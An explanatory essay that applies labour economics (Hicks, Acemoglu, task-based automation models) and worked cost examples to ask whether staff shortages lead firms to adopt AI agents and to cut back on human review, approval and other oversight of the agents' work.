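# Does labour scarcity push firms to hand work to autonomous AI agents before oversight is ready?

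## The question and the terms it needs

Labour is scarce when workers of the kind a firm needs are few or expensive relative to its demand. One response is to buy machines that do some of the work. The historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that scarce labour led nineteenth-century American manufacturers to mechanise sooner than British ones, and Robert Allen has argued that Britain industrialised first because its labour was expensive and its energy cheap. An office in the 2020s can often turn to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task of several steps by taking actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. Agents make mistakes, so a firm that uses them needs oversight, meaning the people, rules and tools it uses to check, limit, stop and correct what they do. Much of that oversight is skilled human work, so a firm that cannot find people to do a job may also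 lack the people to check an agent that does it.

### Adoption, checking and timing

The answer is yes only if three claims all hold. The adoption claim is that firms that struggle to hire bring in agents sooner than they otherwise would. The checking claim is that, among firms that already use agents, those short of staff check the agents' work less. The timing claim is that firms hand tasks to agents before they have adequate oversight for those tasks.

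Evidence that labour scarcity leads firms to adopt agents does not establish that it also leads them to check work less. An accounts office with six clerks and enough invoices for ten might bring in an agent. If the agent does the routine matching and the clerks spend the freed hours reviewing its entries, the office may check its books more closely than before. But if the backlog keeps growing and the clerks accept whatever the agent enters, the shortage has reduced checking. A survey that only counts firms with agents would not distinguish between these outcomes.

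Records of time saved have the same gap. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other accepts it unchecked because it looks good and finishes in six. The second analyst saves more time, so Lijo wants time saved reported next to a separate count of the errors that reach whoever uses the work.

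There is still reason to suspect that the two links go together. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task separately from the cost of verifying the result. In the model, computing power and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating, while scarce expertise raises the cost of verifying, so firms come under pressure to deploy agents without verifying their work. This prediction needs evidence of its own.

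### High wages, unfilled vacancies and small budgets

Labour scarcity can show up as a high wage or as an unfilled vacancy, and the two can affect oversight differently. A firm that pays a high wage may still have every reviewer post filled. An unfilled vacancy here means a job that the firm tried to fill and could not, or filled late or with someone less qualified than it wanted. In that case the firm may have no reviewer, and colleagues have to absorb the work.

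*Increasing Labour Shortages in Europe*, a discussion paper from the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, defines a labour shortage as more vacancies than workers willing or able to take them under the prevailing conditions. Statisticians look at the share of jobs that are vacant, the number of vacancies per unemployed person, or surveys that ask employers whether a lack of labour limits their production. Measures of shortage can disagree widely. Romania's vacancy rate was only 0.7% at the end of 2024, against 4.1% in Belgium and the Netherlands, yet Romania listed 154 shortage occupations, the third-highest count in the EU. Because the definition takes prevailing conditions as given, it can also include shortages that some employers could presumably reduce by offering better jobs. EU-OSHA notes that growing shortages in many sectors go along with low pay or poor working conditions.

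Other employers have a "shortage" that is really a lack of budget. Cybersecurity is a useful case because complaints about staffing are so common there. ISC2 (2025), a professional body that surveyed 16,029 cybersecurity workers, found that 33% worked for organisations without the resources to staff their teams adequately, and 29% for organisations that could not afford people with the skills they needed. Infosecurity Magazine's report on the same survey, *Skills Shortages Trump Headcount as Critical Cyber Challenge*, lists lack of talent (30%) and lack of budget (29%) as almost equally common causes. A team that cannot afford to hire may be as overworked as one with no applicants, and may check an agent as little. But more trained workers would not help it unless they also cost less, so its turn to AI is better described as cost cutting.

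### What an AI agent does

Definitions of an agent vary. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, describes agents as usually able to plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal that a user sets. An agent can send a reply that a chatbot would only draft for a person to send.

The IT help desk is an ordinary place to find an AI agent. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, has one that handles all its internal IT requests. Suppose an employee writes to such a help desk that purchase orders have stopped appearing in the ledger. The agent takes that message as its instruction, rates the problem's urgency and complexity, searches the system logs and queries the connected programs. It traces the fault to an account code that someone renamed in one program but not in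 the other. It writes a short diagnosis and proposes a correction. At Dayos, a qualified engineer has to approve this kind of correction before the agent can carry it out. Once the engineer agrees, the agent changes the record and closes the ticket.

The agent could still complete every other step without the engineer. If its diagnosis was right, the only noticeable difference would be a faster repair, but if it was wrong, orders would post to the wrong account until somebody in accounts found out. For a firm short of engineers, the engineer's approval is the slow part of the process and also the easiest to remove.

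### Safeguards and the human time they use

A safeguard is one part of oversight. The main safeguards differ widely in how much human time they need and when they need it.

| Safeguard | How it works | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The agent waits until a person says yes or no | Seconds or minutes per action, so the total grows with the agent's workload |
| Review of output | A qualified person checks the work before it takes effect | Minutes to hours per piece, often the largest cost |
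| A second person's sign-off | Somebody other than the first reviewer also authorises the work | A further reading of each item, and a second qualified person |
| Testing before release | Staff run the agent on trial cases | A block of skilled time before launch and after each major change |
| Limits on access | Software blocks data and tools that the agent does not need | Set-up time, then occasional upkeep |
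| Logs | Software records each action | Almost none to keep, much more to read |
| Ability to undo | Backups and reversible steps let staff restore the earlier state | Set-up time, then little until something goes wrong |
| Staff who can take over | Employees stay able to do the work by hand | Continuous wages and practice, even while the agent works well |

Review takes a long time because the reviewer has to understand the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on office tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Experts took over an hour each time they graded, ranking two or more finished pieces of work. Lijo calculates from the study's figures that a firm that reviews every output of GPT-5, a 2025 model, can work at most 3.6 times faster than an unaided expert. Review alone takes more than a quarter of the time the job took before, which sets this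 limit. A more accurate model raises the limit only if its work is also quicker to check.

Firms can spend less time on approvals by requiring fewer of them. CodeBuddy, a coding agent that engineers at the Chinese company Tencent use, can read files without permission. It needs permission to edit files or run system commands, but permission to edit lasts until the session ends, and permission to run a command can last for the whole project. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale, and it warns that people who approve too many requests stop reading them. It suggests that firms track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to answer, since very few overrulings or very quick answers may mean that reviewers are approving requests without checking them.

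A second person's sign-off is the safeguard most obviously threatened by a staff shortage. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, allows for this in its *Federal Internal Control Standards* for federal agencies, which require managers to consider dividing key duties between people. Where "limited personnel" make this impractical, managers must design other controls instead. Whether a missing sign-off means weaker oversight therefore depends on what, if anything, replaced it.

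Limits on access are a plausible replacement because they need little staff time once they are in place. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, has an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that names the records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. The hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The director makes one decision a month, however many employees the company has. The cap would stop a transfer of ten times the right amount, but not a small error in one person's salary.

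Logs and staff who can take over from an agent are easier to neglect, because nothing stops working right away when a firm does so. Agents produce records faster than people can read them. They also take over the entry-level tasks that used to teach new employees the job, and IMDA warns that staff may eventually forget how to run a critical process by hand when the agent fails.

### When oversight is ready

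Oversight can be ready for one task and not for another within the same firm. Before its help-desk agent went live, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, such as password resets, a mistake would do little harm and could be fully reversed. The agent settles these with the employee who asked, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. This is a vendor's account of its own product and gives no error counts, but it shows why letting an agent reset passwords without an engineer watching does not necessarily mean that the firm deployed it before oversight was ready.

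Severity and reversibility are not enough without some idea of how often the agent is wrong. Lijo works out the error rate at which review stops being worth the time. Let κ be the average number of minutes a reviewer needs to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes it costs later if nobody finds it. If a share q of drafts contain an error, a first minute of review finds one with a probability of about q/κ, and each find saves c − R minutes. That minute pays for itself only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than one, which puts the threshold at:

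q† = κ / (c − R)

If checking for an error takes five minutes, repairing one takes ten and cleaning up after a missed one takes 600, an agent needs checking when its error rate exceeds 5/590, or about 0.85%.

Showing that an agent errs less often takes a lot of checking. In this example, a firm would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind, and find them all clean, to be 95% confident. The model is simplified (it assumes at most one serious error per draft, for instance), but it implies that a firm with vacancies must first use reviewers' time to learn whether it can save any later. Firms with the fewest reviewers will therefore take the longest to find out.

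Guessing an AI's error rate is a poor substitute for measuring it. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafting AI's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Human reviewers might behave differently.

Oversight is ready for a task when the firm knows roughly how often the agent gets that task wrong, has safeguards that catch or reverse the errors that would do serious harm, and has people with the time and skill to operate them. Some risk always remains, and IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether it is tolerable. That test is weak where customers or patients bear the damage, because a firm can easily tolerate harm that falls on others, so the decision has to count harm to outsiders too.

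### Other reasons to adopt agents

Firms also adopt agents for reasons unrelated to hiring. AI has become cheaper and better, so a task that was not worth automating two years ago may be now. A firm with plenty of applicants may still want to cut its wage bill. It may fear that competitors using agents will undercut it. Or its managers may want an AI project to show the board because AI is fashionable.

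Firms mostly cite efficiency as their motive for using AI. In a report for S&P Global that draws on a 2026 survey of companies, De Lima, Johnston and Malin found that 64% named process efficiency as an aim of their AI projects, 59% named employee productivity and 24% named a reduction in head count. Only 22% of projects aimed at full autonomy. Scarcity could still be a motive, because a manager who cannot fill vacancies might well choose "productivity" in a survey. One healthcare company told the same research group that its data-centre team was understaffed and struggled to recruit.

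Other reasons for adopting agents can make scarcity look more important than it is. A firm with a full order book posts more vacancies and also has more money for software, so vacancies and software spending will rise together even if neither causes the other. These reasons can also make scarcity look like the cause of reduced checking. If an agent's error rate falls so low that review is no longer worthwhile, a sensible firm reviews less, whether or not it is short of staff.

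### Natural experiments and instruments

Because so many forces act at once, comparing firms with and without vacancies proves little. Ideally a researcher would choose firms at random and make it harder for them to hire, but this is hardly possible. The usual substitute is a natural experiment, an event outside employers' control, such as a war or a change in immigration law, that makes labour scarce in some places and not in others. Suppose a government closes a visa route that coastal hotels relied on and inland hotels did not. Over the next two years, the share of hotels with AI agents rises by nine percentage points on the coast and by five inland. Subtracting the inland rise from the coastal one removes the effects of cheaper AI and fashion, which reached both groups. The closure then accounts for the remaining four points, provided that the share would otherwise have risen equally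 in both groups.

Where no such event exists, researchers may use an instrument, a measure that should affect technology choice only through its effect on hiring difficulty. The share of a firm's staff close to retirement could serve, since retirements open vacancies whatever the firm thinks of AI. Suppose that among firms where this share is ten percentage points higher, the share of posts unfilled is four points higher and the share of firms using agents is one point higher. Dividing one by four gives an estimate that each extra point of unfilled posts raises adoption by a quarter of a point. The estimate fails if the measure affects adoption in some other way, for example if firms with older staff also run older software that agents cannot operate. Data can rarely rule out every such possibility, so the estimate's credibility depends on how well researchers can argue against them.

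Either method could test the checking link, but the researcher would need records of the checking itself. For the hotels, these would show how many of the agents' bookings and refunds a person examined before and after the closure, and how many errors reached guests. Even with these records, the comparison could be misleading, because the closure also changes which hotels have agents. If the hotels that adopt agents only under pressure were already careless, adopters on the coast will check less on average even though no hotel has changed its habits.

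## Theory: when scarce labour leads firms to adopt machines

For almost a century, economists have debated whether scarce labour leads firms to adopt machines. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that a rise in the price of one input to production relative to the others is "itself a spur to invention", particularly to inventions that use less of that input. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu quotes this passage and works out when the argument holds.

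Hicks distinguished "induced" inventions, which result from a change in prices, from "autonomous" ones, which would have come anyway. A firm that adopts an AI agent because agents have become cheap is responding to an autonomous invention, even if it also has vacancies. Hicks also expected employers to respond slowly. As a reviewer in The Spectator (1933) explained, employers can move their capital into labour-saving equipment only as their old equipment wears out, which takes years. A firm that subscribes to an AI agent doesn't have to wait, so it could respond to a shortage much faster than a mill owner.

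If expensive labour encourages firms to adopt machines, they should adopt fewer where labour is cheap. Acemoglu gives an example from the historian Mark Elvin, who suggested that Chinese spinners had a sophisticated wheel for hemp in the fourteenth century but later abandoned it and never used it for cotton, largely because labour was too cheap for the wheel to be profitable.

### Why scarcity can also discourage machines

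Labour scarcity also discourages firms from adopting new technology. It leaves fewer workers to use a machine, and it raises wages, which cuts the profits that would pay for one. Suppose a delivery company with 100 drivers can buy route-planning software for £1,800 a week, and the software saves each driver an hour a week, worth £20. The weekly saving is £2,000, so the software is worth buying. If a shortage leaves the company with 60 drivers and raises the value of an hour to £25, the saving falls to £1,500 and the software is no longer worth buying.

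Standard growth models predict the same outcome for whole economies. In the neoclassical model, labour and capital produce output under constant returns to scale, so doubling both doubles output. With fewer workers, an additional machine adds less output, so firms install fewer machines, and any technology built into new machines spreads more slowly. In models where innovators develop new products for profit, a smaller workforce makes a new product less profitable, so fewer innovators enter the market. Hicks's argument therefore holds only under some further condition, such as the one in Acemoglu's paper.

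### The condition for scarcity to encourage technology

Let G(L, Z, θ) be output, where L is the amount of labour, Z stands for the other inputs, such as land and capital, and θ is the level of technology. Technology of level θ costs C(θ), and each further step up costs more than the last. In equilibrium, the economy settles on the level θ* that maximises

G(L, Z, θ) − C(θ)

At θ*, the last small improvement in technology adds as much output as it costs. A fall in L therefore raises θ* if it increases the output a further improvement would add, and lowers θ* if it reduces that output.

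Acemoglu calls technology strongly labour-saving if a higher θ lowers the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker, and strongly labour-complementary if a higher θ raises it. By this definition, the route-planning software is labour-complementary, because one more driver adds more deliveries with the software than without it. It still saves labour in the everyday sense, because the company can make the same deliveries with fewer drivers.

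Acemoglu's main theorem is that scarcity encourages technological advances if technology is strongly labour-saving and discourages them if it is strongly labour-complementary. With a single kind of technology, the result follows from differentiating the condition for the best θ:

dθ*/dL = (∂²G/∂L∂θ) / (C″(θ) − ∂²G/∂θ²)

The denominator is positive because the cost of further improvements keeps rising while their benefit does not. The fraction's sign therefore depends on the numerator, which measures how technology changes the marginal product of labour. If the numerator is negative, less labour leads to more technology. With several technologies, the theorem also requires that progress in one does not reduce the benefit of progress in another.

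Intuitively, workers and better machines affect each other's value symmetrically. If a better machine makes an additional worker less valuable, then an additional worker also makes a better machine less valuable, so the better machine is worth more when there are fewer workers.

The model has no unfilled vacancies because wages adjust until labour supply meets demand. But the same reasoning applies to a firm that cannot fill its posts at the going wage. Its L is fixed at its current number of staff, and it chooses the θ that suits that number.

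### A numerical example

In Acemoglu's example, K is capital, T is land, and a higher θ shifts tasks from labour to capital:

G = 3[θK^(1/3) + (1 − θ)L^(1/3)]T^(2/3) and C = 3θ²/2

Set K and T equal to one. Raising θ slightly then adds output at the rate 3(1 − L^(1/3)) and costs 3θ. Equating the two gives

θ* = 1 − L^(1/3)

The wage equals the marginal product of labour, which is (1 − θ)L^(−2/3). Once technology has adjusted to θ*, this simplifies to L^(−1/3), so the wage rises as labour becomes scarcer.

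Suppose that L is 1/64. Its cube root is 1/4, so θ is 3/4 and the wage is 4. The government then sets a minimum wage of 5. Firms cut employment until one more worker is worth 5 to them, which happens at L = 1/125, and θ rises to 4/5. The 25% wage increase cuts employment by almost half. Part of that cut comes from the change in technology, because employment would have fallen only to about 1/89 if θ had stayed at 3/4.

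The figures also confirm that this technology is labour-saving. With employment still at 1/64, raising θ from 3/4 to 4/5 would lower the marginal product of labour from 4 to 3.2.

A minimum wage has the same effect on technology as labour scarcity here because employers still demand less labour as the wage rises, even after technology has adjusted. Acemoglu shows that the two can have very different effects when this condition does not hold, so evidence about high wages does not necessarily apply to labour shortages.

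### Adoption without a gain in output

A labour shortage can lead firms to adopt a machine without making the economy any more productive. In a fully competitive economy where firms choose technology themselves, each firm has already picked the θ that gives the most output net of the technology's cost, so a small change in θ barely changes net output. Economists call this the envelope theorem. In the example, with L at 1/64, moving θ from 3/4 to 4/5 lowers net output, G − C, from about 1.594 to 1.590.

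Acemoglu applies the point to Habakkuk's comparison of America and Britain. Scarce labour may well have led American manufacturers to adopt machines that used more capital. But if markets were fully competitive, British manufacturers, who had more workers, would have lost output by copying them. Otherwise they would already have bought the machines. Acemoglu therefore does not count such adoption as a technological advance.

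Labour scarcity can bring a real gain if firms use too little technology to begin with. Firms underuse a technology when adopting it creates knowledge that other firms can use, because they ignore that benefit when deciding whether to adopt. They also underuse it when a monopolist develops it and sells it above cost, as in Acemoglu's main theorem. The market for AI agents partly fits both conditions, since a few developers sell to many firms that learn from each other. But a firm that adopts an agent because it cannot hire may only be limiting its losses from the shortage, and will not necessarily become more productive than it was before.

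### Machines that take over tasks

Whether a technology is labour-saving depends on how it enters production. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics, output is H(Z, θ)L^β, with β between zero and one. Better technology multiplies every worker's output, so it always raises the marginal product of labour, and labour scarcity always discourages such technology.

A technology that makes workers more productive can still be labour-saving if the firm has little use for the extra capacity. Suppose a mill has ten looms and each needs its own weaver, so a sixth weaver can run a sixth loom. If a new device lets one weaver tend two looms, five weavers can run all ten, and a sixth would add no output.

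Task-based models describe automation more directly. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, trace them back to a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. These models divide production into many tasks, and firms assign each task to workers or machines according to cost. In the version that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) use in *Demographics and Automation*, W is the wage, A is a worker's productivity relative to a machine's, and P is the rental price of the machine. The firm automates a task that a machine is able to do if

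W/A > P

Suppose a clerk earns £24 an hour and processes 12 invoices in that time, so each invoice costs £2. A machine that costs £2.20 per invoice is not worth using. If a labour shortage pushes the clerk's wage up to £30, each invoice costs £2.50 by hand, and the firm switches to the machine. Because only relative cost matters, people can keep their jobs even when AI is more productive at every task, as *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) points out.

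Machines that take over workers' tasks tend to be labour-saving because the same number of people are left with fewer tasks, so one more worker adds less. Acemoglu shows that this always holds in a version of the model with an additional fixed input and decreasing returns to labour and capital. In a simpler version, it depends on factors such as labour's share of income.

Automation in turn affects the demand for workers. *Automation*, a research review by Restrepo (2023), separates the displacement effect, by which workers lose tasks, from the productivity effect, by which lower costs increase output and so raise demand for workers in the remaining tasks. The productivity effect is larger when the machine is much cheaper than the worker, which is more likely when the worker's skills are scarce. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation can therefore raise the wages of the workers it displaces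 if the savings are large enough. But in their model, a higher wage always makes firms more willing to automate, whatever automation then does to wages.

Acemoglu uses a model that runs over many periods to show how technology can be labour-saving even though wages have long risen alongside it. At any given moment, replacing workers lowers the value of one more worker, but the effort to replace them adds to a stock of knowledge that raises output and wages later.

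American wage data fit the displacement effect. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016 and found that when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups. The comparison cannot show whether wages fell in absolute terms, because any productivity gain shared by all the groups cancels out.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used data on ageing to test whether labour scarcity leads firms to adopt robots. They reasoned that factories rely on workers up to the age of 55 for manual production, so an ageing population makes these workers scarce. Between 1993 and 2014, a ten-percentage-point larger increase in the ratio of older to younger workers was associated with 1.6 more industrial robots per thousand workers; the average increase was about three. The pattern was very similar when they used past birth rates as an instrument,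 which rules out the possibility that robots had changed the age structure by attracting or deterring migrants.

They found no such effect on manual machine tools or on computers, which they class as broadly labour-augmenting, meaning they make workers more productive without taking over their tasks. This is good evidence that labour scarcity speeds up the adoption of machines that replace the scarce workers, but not necessarily of technology in general. Whether scarcity also speeds up the adoption of AI agents depends on whether they are more like robots or computers.

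### Which case AI agents fall into

An AI agent can be both labour-saving and labour-complementary. It saves labour on the tasks it takes over, such as matching invoices. It also needs people to set it up, instruct it and deal with its mistakes, and it complements their labour because each of them can get more done with it. *Tasks At Work* warns against assuming that a technology that "augments" workers also raises their pay, because demand for what they produce may be limited. If AI agents double the number of tickets each person on a support team can close, and the number of tickets stays the same, the team needs fewer people.

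In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), AI can be either a tool that complements cognitive workers or an autonomous agent that replaces some or all of their work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, explain how these two uses of AI combine within one job. They treat a job as a sequence of steps, each of which a person can either do or give to AI. The person spends time instructing the AI and checking its work. Each attempt has some chance of failing, and the person has to try again if it does. But when AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one.

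Take their example of three steps, reading the times as minutes:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to instruct and check one AI attempt | Chance of success | Expected time with AI alone on this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm assigns each step separately, the first two are quicker by hand and only the third is quicker with AI, so the work takes 35.4 minutes in total. If AI does all three in a row, the person spends four minutes per attempt, and each attempt has a 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 26%, chance of success. The expected time is then 4/0.2565, or 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore gives AI all three steps, including the second, which AI usually gets wrong.

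The agent has cut human time by more than half, and all the remaining time is spent instructing and checking it. Demirer and colleagues call this work "AI management labor" and distinguish it from manual labour, which people do by hand. For the economy as a whole, they assume that the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of labour is below one, so a change in their relative cost changes the ratio in which firms use them less than proportionately. More firms find AI worthwhile when AI management labour becomes cheaper, so fewer do when it is scarce and expensive. The elasticity is assumed, not estimated, so the model does not show how strong this effect is.

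The model also has an implication for wages that is not spelled out in the paper. In the short-run version, one kind of worker does everything and each further use of the AI is free. A higher wage then raises the cost of every arrangement by the same proportion, so it cannot change which one is cheapest. If using the AI takes less human time, the firm should use it at any wage. Labour scarcity can change the decision only through costs that do not rise with the wage, such as the cost of connecting the agent to the firm's systems.

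Suppose a firm runs the three-step job 10,000 times a year, the AI agent would save it 3,300 hours, and the agent's fixed costs are £110,000 a year. If labour costs £30 an hour, the saving is £99,000 and the firm does not adopt the agent. If a labour shortage raises that to £36 an hour, the saving is £118,800 and the firm does adopt it. But if the shortage also forces the firm to turn away a fifth of its business, the saving falls to about £95,000, which is again less than the agent costs. Here too, scarcity makes each hour saved more valuable but can reduce the number of hours that can be saved.

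### What each case predicts

If agents mainly replace the workers who are scarce, firms that struggle to hire should adopt them sooner than similar firms that don't. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the response is strongest in industries that rely heavily on the scarce workers and where automation is technically easier. For agents, this would suggest the strongest response in work such as customer support and bookkeeping. Adoption should also slow if hiring becomes easier, at least among firms that have not yet paid the agent's fixed costs.

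Data on agents that people have already built partly fit this prediction. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) measured how closely about 888,000 files of instructions for AI agents matched the tasks of 748 US occupations. The files came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, better-paid occupations matched more closely, as expected if handing over expensive work is worth more. Among occupations that require a master's degree or more, the relationship reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that such work may be hard to specify in advance, or that these professionals can decide for themselves how quickly to turn it into routines. But a high wage may reflect the kind of work as much as a shortage of workers, and the people who publish these files are mostly technically skilled early adopters, so the study provides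 little evidence about firms with vacancies.

If agents mainly depend on the workers who are scarce, scarcity would slow adoption. A law firm that cannot find experienced lawyers would have nobody to tell an agent what a contract must achieve, so it would adopt fewer agents than a well-staffed competitor. Agents would spread fastest where skilled workers are plentiful, and hiring and adoption would rise together.

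Most firms need both skilled and unskilled workers. Acemoglu notes that the theorem applies separately to each group as long as only one becomes scarcer. By this reasoning, an insurer short of claims clerks but not of experienced adjusters would adopt agents sooner, while one short only of adjusters would adopt them later. If both groups are scarce, theory alone cannot show whether adoption speeds up or slows down, because that depends on which effect is larger.

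In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages fall during the transition for workers whom AI can replace and rise for those whose work complements it. As agents spread, they could therefore ease a shortage of clerks but worsen a shortage of people able to direct them.

In Acemoglu's version with several industries, the same labour shortage can speed up the adoption of technology in industries where it is labour-saving and slow it down where it is labour-complementary. A survey that pools both kinds of industry could therefore find almost no link between vacancies and the use of AI agents, even if the link were strong in each kind.

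The prediction that a shortage of skilled staff slows adoption also assumes that firms give each agent the human time it needs. But checking an agent's work uses scarce labour, so a firm that is short of staff can still adopt agents by checking them less.

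## Theory: why a staff shortage can also reduce checking

Reviewing an agent's work takes skilled staff, so a staff shortage can raise the cost of checking the agent as well as the cost of doing the job by hand. For instance, an insurer that cannot hire claims handlers is short of the people who could tell whether an agent has settled a claim correctly.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls this rise in the cost of review "verification cost disease". Experienced reviewers work faster, but if they are scarce, their wages can rise by more than their speed. For example, a junior on £40 an hour who needs 15 minutes costs £10 per review, while an expert on £160 an hour who needs six minutes costs £16.

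### A worked example

The following example uses made-up figures and does not come from a published model. An insurer has a stream of similar claims, each of which takes a worker 0.4 hours. An agent costs £2 per claim and gets 4% of them wrong. A reviewer needs 0.25 hours per claim and catches 75% of the agent's errors, so 1% of reviewed claims still contain an error. Each uncaught error costs the insurer £500. The example ignores workers' own errors and the time needed to correct the errors a reviewer catches.

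If workers earn w an hour and reviewers earn r, the expected cost of a claim in pounds is:

- Worker: 0.4w
- Reviewed agent: 2 + 0.25r + 0.01 × 500 = 7 + 0.25r
- Unreviewed agent: 2 + 0.04 × 500 = 22

| Situation | Worker | Reviewed agent | Unreviewed agent | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone earns £40 | £16 | £17 | £22 | Worker |
| Everyone earns £70 | £28 | £24.50 | £22 | Unreviewed agent |
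| Workers earn £70, reviewers £40 | £28 | £17 | £22 | Reviewed agent |
| Everyone earns £70, an uncaught error costs £800 | £28 | £27.50 | £34 | Reviewed agent |
| Everyone earns £70, an uncaught error costs £1,500 | £28 | £34.50 | £62 | Worker |

When workers and reviewers both earn £40, the insurer keeps its workers. When both earn £70, it hands the claims to the agent and doesn't pay for review. If workers earn £70 but reviewers still earn £40, it uses the agent and pays for review. In this example, the insurer stops checking only when both workers and reviewers are scarce.

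As the common wage rises, the insurer switches from workers to the reviewed agent at about £47 and drops review at £60. A mild shortage could therefore lead firms to use agents under supervision, and only a severe one would lead them to stop supervising.

The cost of an uncaught error matters as much as the wage. If everyone is paid £70, the unreviewed agent is cheapest when that cost is below about £583, the reviewed agent is cheapest between there and £850, and the worker is cheapest above £850. The same shortage can therefore lead a firm to stop checking agents in one department and to keep using workers instead of agents in another.

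### When review pays

Review pays when the loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per uncaught error > hours per review × reviewer's wage

In the example, the left side is 0.04 × 0.75 × £500, or £15. The right side is £10 when reviewers earn £40 and £17.50 when they earn £70.

A better agent can also make review cost more than it saves, and more errors may then reach customers. At a wage of £55, the insurer uses the reviewed agent, and 1% of claims go out wrong. If the agent's error rate halves to 2%, review prevents £7.50 of loss per claim but costs £13.75, so the insurer drops it. The share of claims that go out wrong then doubles to 2%. The insurer still gains because it saves more on review than it loses on the extra errors.

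Firms can also keep reviewing an agent's work but spend less time on it. In Lijo's model, a reviewer decides how many minutes to spend on each draft, and each further minute is less likely to reveal an error. As long as the agent errs often enough to be worth checking, the share of drafts that go out wrong settles at the threshold κ/(c − R), with all three quantities measured in minutes. If the loss from a faulty draft is instead a fixed sum of money, it is worth fewer minutes of a reviewer's time when wages are higher, so the threshold rises. Ignoring repair time, a wage increase from £40 to £70 raises the share of drafts that go out wrong by 75%, even though the firm still reviews every draft. A record of whether someone reviewed each draft would not show this change.

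### When employees decide how much to check

A firm can require review, but the employee who uses the agent often decides how carefully to do it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who chooses whether to give a task to AI or do it themselves, and how much effort to put into checking the AI's result, based on how success, failure and effort affect them personally. The employer may lose more from a failure than the employee does.

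Huang and colleagues find that small differences in how well people spot AI errors can lead to abrupt switches between manual work, checked delegation and unchecked delegation. When they add a limit on the employee's time, some employees who would otherwise work by hand delegate without checking. These employees no longer have time to do the task themselves, and they are too poor at spotting errors for checking to be worth the effort.

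The insurance example gives a similar result if the firm can hire only less qualified reviewers. If these reviewers catch 40% of the agent's errors instead of 75%, review prevents only £8 of loss per claim, so it costs more than it saves at any wage above £32. The insurer keeps its workers until the wage reaches £55 and then switches directly to using the agent without review. Filling vacancies with less qualified people can therefore reduce checking even if every post is filled.

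Employers can counteract this by paying employees for observable checking, which in the model leads a wider range of employees to check. This adds to the employer's costs, though, and requires a way to tell careful review from a quick click on "approve".

### When no reviewer is available at any wage

Some firms cannot find a reviewer however much they offer. The wage then understates the cost of review, which is the value of the other work existing staff could do in that time. In the original example, each review prevents £15 of loss, so an hour of four reviews prevents £60. If a growing backlog makes an hour of other work worth £90 to the insurer, it will stop reviewing even if its reviewers earn only £40 an hour. Wage data would not show this pressure, which is one reason to measure vacancies as well.

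Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team with fixed hours and tasks that arrive at random. AI writes a first draft, a person reviews it, and some of the errors that slip through come back to the team as rework. They show that as the queue grows, a rational reviewer checks only the riskier drafts and spends less time on each. This is because each minute of review adds more delay to the rest of the queue when the queue is longer.

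The model also sets a limit on how far skipping review can help. AI relieves an overloaded team only if review and expected rework together take less human time than doing the task by hand, and if enough of the work goes through the AI. Suppose that the insurer's own team needs 12.5 hours to put an uncaught error right. A claim then takes the following amount of the team's time:

- Worker: 0.4 hours
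- Reviewed agent: 0.25 + 0.01 × 12.5 = 0.375 hours
- Unreviewed agent: 0.04 × 12.5 = 0.5 hours

Here, dropping review would make the team's backlog worse. Skipping review saves time only if an uncaught error takes less than about 8.3 hours to repair. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that even then, waiting times can grow while the average time per task falls, because a few long repairs delay every task queued behind them.

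This also changes the effect of wages. At £40 an hour, 12.5 hours of repair cost £500, as in the original example. At £70 an hour, they cost £875, which raises the cost of the unreviewed agent to £37 per claim. The reviewed agent costs £28.25 and the worker £28, so the insurer would keep its workers. Labour scarcity is therefore most likely to reduce checking where errors lead to refunds, lost customers or harm to others, and least likely to where the same overstretched team has to fix the errors. Even then, a manager under pressure to clear this week's queue may skip review because the repairs come later.

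### When outsiders bear part of the loss

A firm that follows the rule counts only its own losses. Suppose an uncaught error costs the insurer £500 and the policyholder £300, or £800 in total. When everyone is paid £70, the insurer's costs are the same as before, so it chooses the unreviewed agent at £22 per claim. But policyholders also lose an average of £12 per claim, which brings the total cost to £34, compared with £27.50 with review.

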